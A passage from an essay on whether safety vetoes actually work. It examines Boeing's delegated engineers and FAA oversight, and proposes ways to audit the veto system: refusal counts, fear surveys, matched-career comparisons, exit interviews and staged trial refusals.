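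In September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced that, after the redesign, a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated engineer to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The engineer had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards. The FAA did not say whether the engineer gave in, or what happened to them afterwards.

The proposed fine for this and hundreds of quality violations between September 2023 and February 2024 was $3,139,319. A single 737 MAX sells for tens of millions of dollars, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent. Boeing paid it in full in January 2026, but the public learned of the payment only in September, according to Tolomia's *Boeing Paid $3.1M FAA Safety Fine Without Public Disclosure*. Soltes had said the engineers wanted to hear stories of the new system working, and a prompt announcement would have given them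 one.

One incident among 1,000 engineers doesn't show that the redesign failed, and it may have come to light because the new reporting channels worked. But these investigations are more likely to uncover pressure that an engineer resisted than pressure that an engineer gave in to. Pressure in the factories was still common. In May 2024 Boeing surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing staff, a different group from the delegated engineers. Only 47% responded favourably to a statement that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024).

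The FAA has since given Boeing more responsibility. In May 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. Airworthiness certificates are the final approval for each new aircraft, and the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue them for the 737 MAX after the crashes and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of these aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported comparable findings about production quality in both sets of weeks, and in July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

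Alternating weeks is a clever test because the two reviewers judge similar aircraft from the same factory, but only one works for Boeing. If Boeing's staff had been too frightened to refuse, they would probably have found fewer faults than the FAA did. But everybody knew that the FAA was comparing the results, which gave managers a strong reason not to pressure the delegated staff. The test also covered only the last stage of production, so it provides little evidence about engineers who approve designs.

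In November 2026 the US transport department's inspector general announced an audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German news report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*. The audit will examine the FAA's revised method of assessing risk. The announced topics don't include whether delegated engineers feel free to refuse, though the audit could cover that too.

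### Count refusals and overrides

The expert panel asked Boeing for measures of whether its changes had worked. Boeing provided none, and panel members concluded that it wasn't actively monitoring the changes. An organisation with any kind of safety veto could avoid this by running five checks: counting refusals, surveying the people who hold the veto, comparing their careers, interviewing leavers and staging trial refusals. Whoever runs the checks should have no say over the veto holders' pay. At Boeing, the supervisors who had authority over delegated engineers' pay also took part in the annual audits of those engineers' FAA work.

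The count should include how many files each holder received, how many they first thought unsafe, how many they formally refused and how many went ahead anyway. Recording first opinions matters because a manager may change the holder's mind before they formally refuse. It is a bad sign if holders often change their opinions without new evidence or refuse less often near a deadline. For example, if inspectors refuse 6% of aircraft in the first two months of a quarter but only 2% in the last month, when delivery targets fall due, safer aircraft probably don't explain the drop.

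Zero refusals can mean that the projects are safe or that the veto holders are afraid to refuse. An outside expert can help distinguish the two by re-examining a random sample of approved files. If 4% of approvals were wrong, an expert who recognises bad approvals would have an 87% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50. But even if the expert finds none, the share of bad approvals could still be almost 6%.

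A high number of refusals can be equally ambiguous, since it may come from poor projects, timid reviewers or good protection. There may be no overrides because veto holders have stopped refusing projects when they expect to be overruled. Some overrides also happen outside the company, and a count kept by Boeing might not include them. FAA staff told the FAA panel that their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled delegated engineers and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting them.

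### Survey fear through an outsider

An outsider should ask veto holders whether anyone has pressed them to approve something in the past twelve months and, separately, whether they would expect to suffer for refusing. The wording should stay the same each year. At Boeing, a twelve-month limit would have shown how much of the 14% was about old incidents.

Fear that stays high for years after reported pressure has fallen is a bad result. The result is worse if people who have recently refused something are more afraid than those who haven't, because their fear probably comes from experience.

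A low figure can mislead if frightened people don't answer or don't trust the survey. Boeing employees told the panel that they doubted the anonymity of Speak Up, the company's reporting system. Some also said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before the panel interviewed them. Such a briefing may be harmless, but it could easily make people more careful about what they say. Randomly altering answers, as was done in the Bangladeshi factories, would make it harder to tell how any one person in a group of 1,000 had answered.

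An average can also hide poor results in one department. Boeing's delegated engineers who worked away from its main plants at Renton and Everett felt less supported than their colleagues there. Publishing results for each site would reveal such differences, but results for a team of five could also reveal who complained, so those for small teams need to be combined.

### Compare refusers with matched colleagues

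To check for quiet retaliation, an analyst can pair each person who refused something with a colleague who didn't, matched by job, site, seniority and earlier appraisals, and compare their raises, bonuses, promotions, assignments and furlough rankings. The comparison should ideally cover at least three years, since audit partners who issued adverse opinions suffered for that long. If those who refused fall behind their colleagues only after the refusal, that suggests retaliation.

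This check is unreliable with few pairs. If raises normally vary by about two percentage points between similar people, an average gap of one point across 12 pairs could easily be due to chance, but the same gap across 100 pairs would be hard to attribute to chance.

A similar calculation works for layoffs. Suppose 20 engineers have recently refused something and the company dismisses 5% of staff. If refusing makes no difference, on average one of the 20 would lose their job. The probability of three or more losing their jobs would be about 8%, and of four or more, less than 2%. Four dismissals would therefore justify an investigation, though they wouldn't prove retaliation, because the 20 might all work on a project that the company is closing.

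Finding no gap between holders who refuse and holders who approve can also be misleading. If only people with secure positions dare to refuse, they may suffer little, while everyone else avoids harm by approving. Veto holders as a group may also have worse prospects than engineers without a veto, which a comparison within the group can't show. The analyst should therefore also compare all the holders with similar staff who have no veto.

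### Interview people who leave

Edward Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, had no safety veto, but his case shows that personnel records can omit why someone left. In June 2018 he urged the head of the 737 programme to pause production because exhausted staff were bypassing procedures. Pierson recalled that when they met in July, he said the military would stop work in such circumstances, and the programme head replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Pierson retired early that August. The House Transportation Committee found that he left mainly because he thought managers weren't taking safety seriously enough, but a personnel file could accurately record his retirement as voluntary. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described caused the crashes.

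An outsider should interview former veto-holders some months after they leave, once they have received their final payments and no longer need a reference. The organisation should promise in writing not to enforce any non-disparagement clause against them for what they say. The interviewer could ask whether they ever approved something they thought was unsafe, and whether they would take the post again. It is a bad sign if several people who left at different times describe pressure from the same manager, or if there is a pattern of people leaving within a year of a refusal.

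People who leave may be angrier than those who stay, or they may have left for a better salary and see no reason to make enemies. Frightened people with specialised skills may stay because they have nowhere else to go, so a low departure rate isn't necessarily good news. It helps to compare departures with those at another employer. The expert panel heard that experienced delegated engineers were leaving Boeing, but it found a similar problem among the FAA staff who oversaw them, so retaliation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

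### Run trial refusals

An organisation can also test the veto directly. With the holder's consent, the board has them refuse a minor project without telling the project's managers that the refusal is a test. An observer records whether work stops, who contacts the holder and what they say. The result is bad if work continues, someone asks the holder's boss to deal with the problem, or the managers quickly find a more agreeable reviewer. After a few days, the board reveals the test and notes in the holder's file that it ordered the refusal, so that nobody counts it against the holder.

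Managers who accept a two-day delay to a minor project may behave differently when a refusal threatens a major launch. They may also behave well because they suspect a test. The FAA usually gave Boeing one or two weeks' notice of routine audits, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In early 2024, the FAA gave about 48 hours' notice of a special audit of 737 MAX production, which led to 97 allegations of noncompliance against Boeing. That audit was also unusually large, so the short notice may explain only part of the result.

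A trial refusal tests the managers, but it doesn't show whether a holder would refuse without an order from the board. To test this, the organisation can slip a file with a known fault into the normal workload, with safeguards so that it can't lead to a real product. A holder who approves it may have been afraid or may have missed the fault. Giving the same file to similar reviewers with no deadline helps to tell which. If 16 of 20 reject it when they have plenty of time but only 8 of 20 reject it when a manager is waiting, pressure is probably affecting their decisions, though the cause could be haste rather than fear.

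Managers who have been through a few trials may ignore a real refusal because they think it is another test. The rules should therefore require everyone to treat a refusal as real until the board cancels it.
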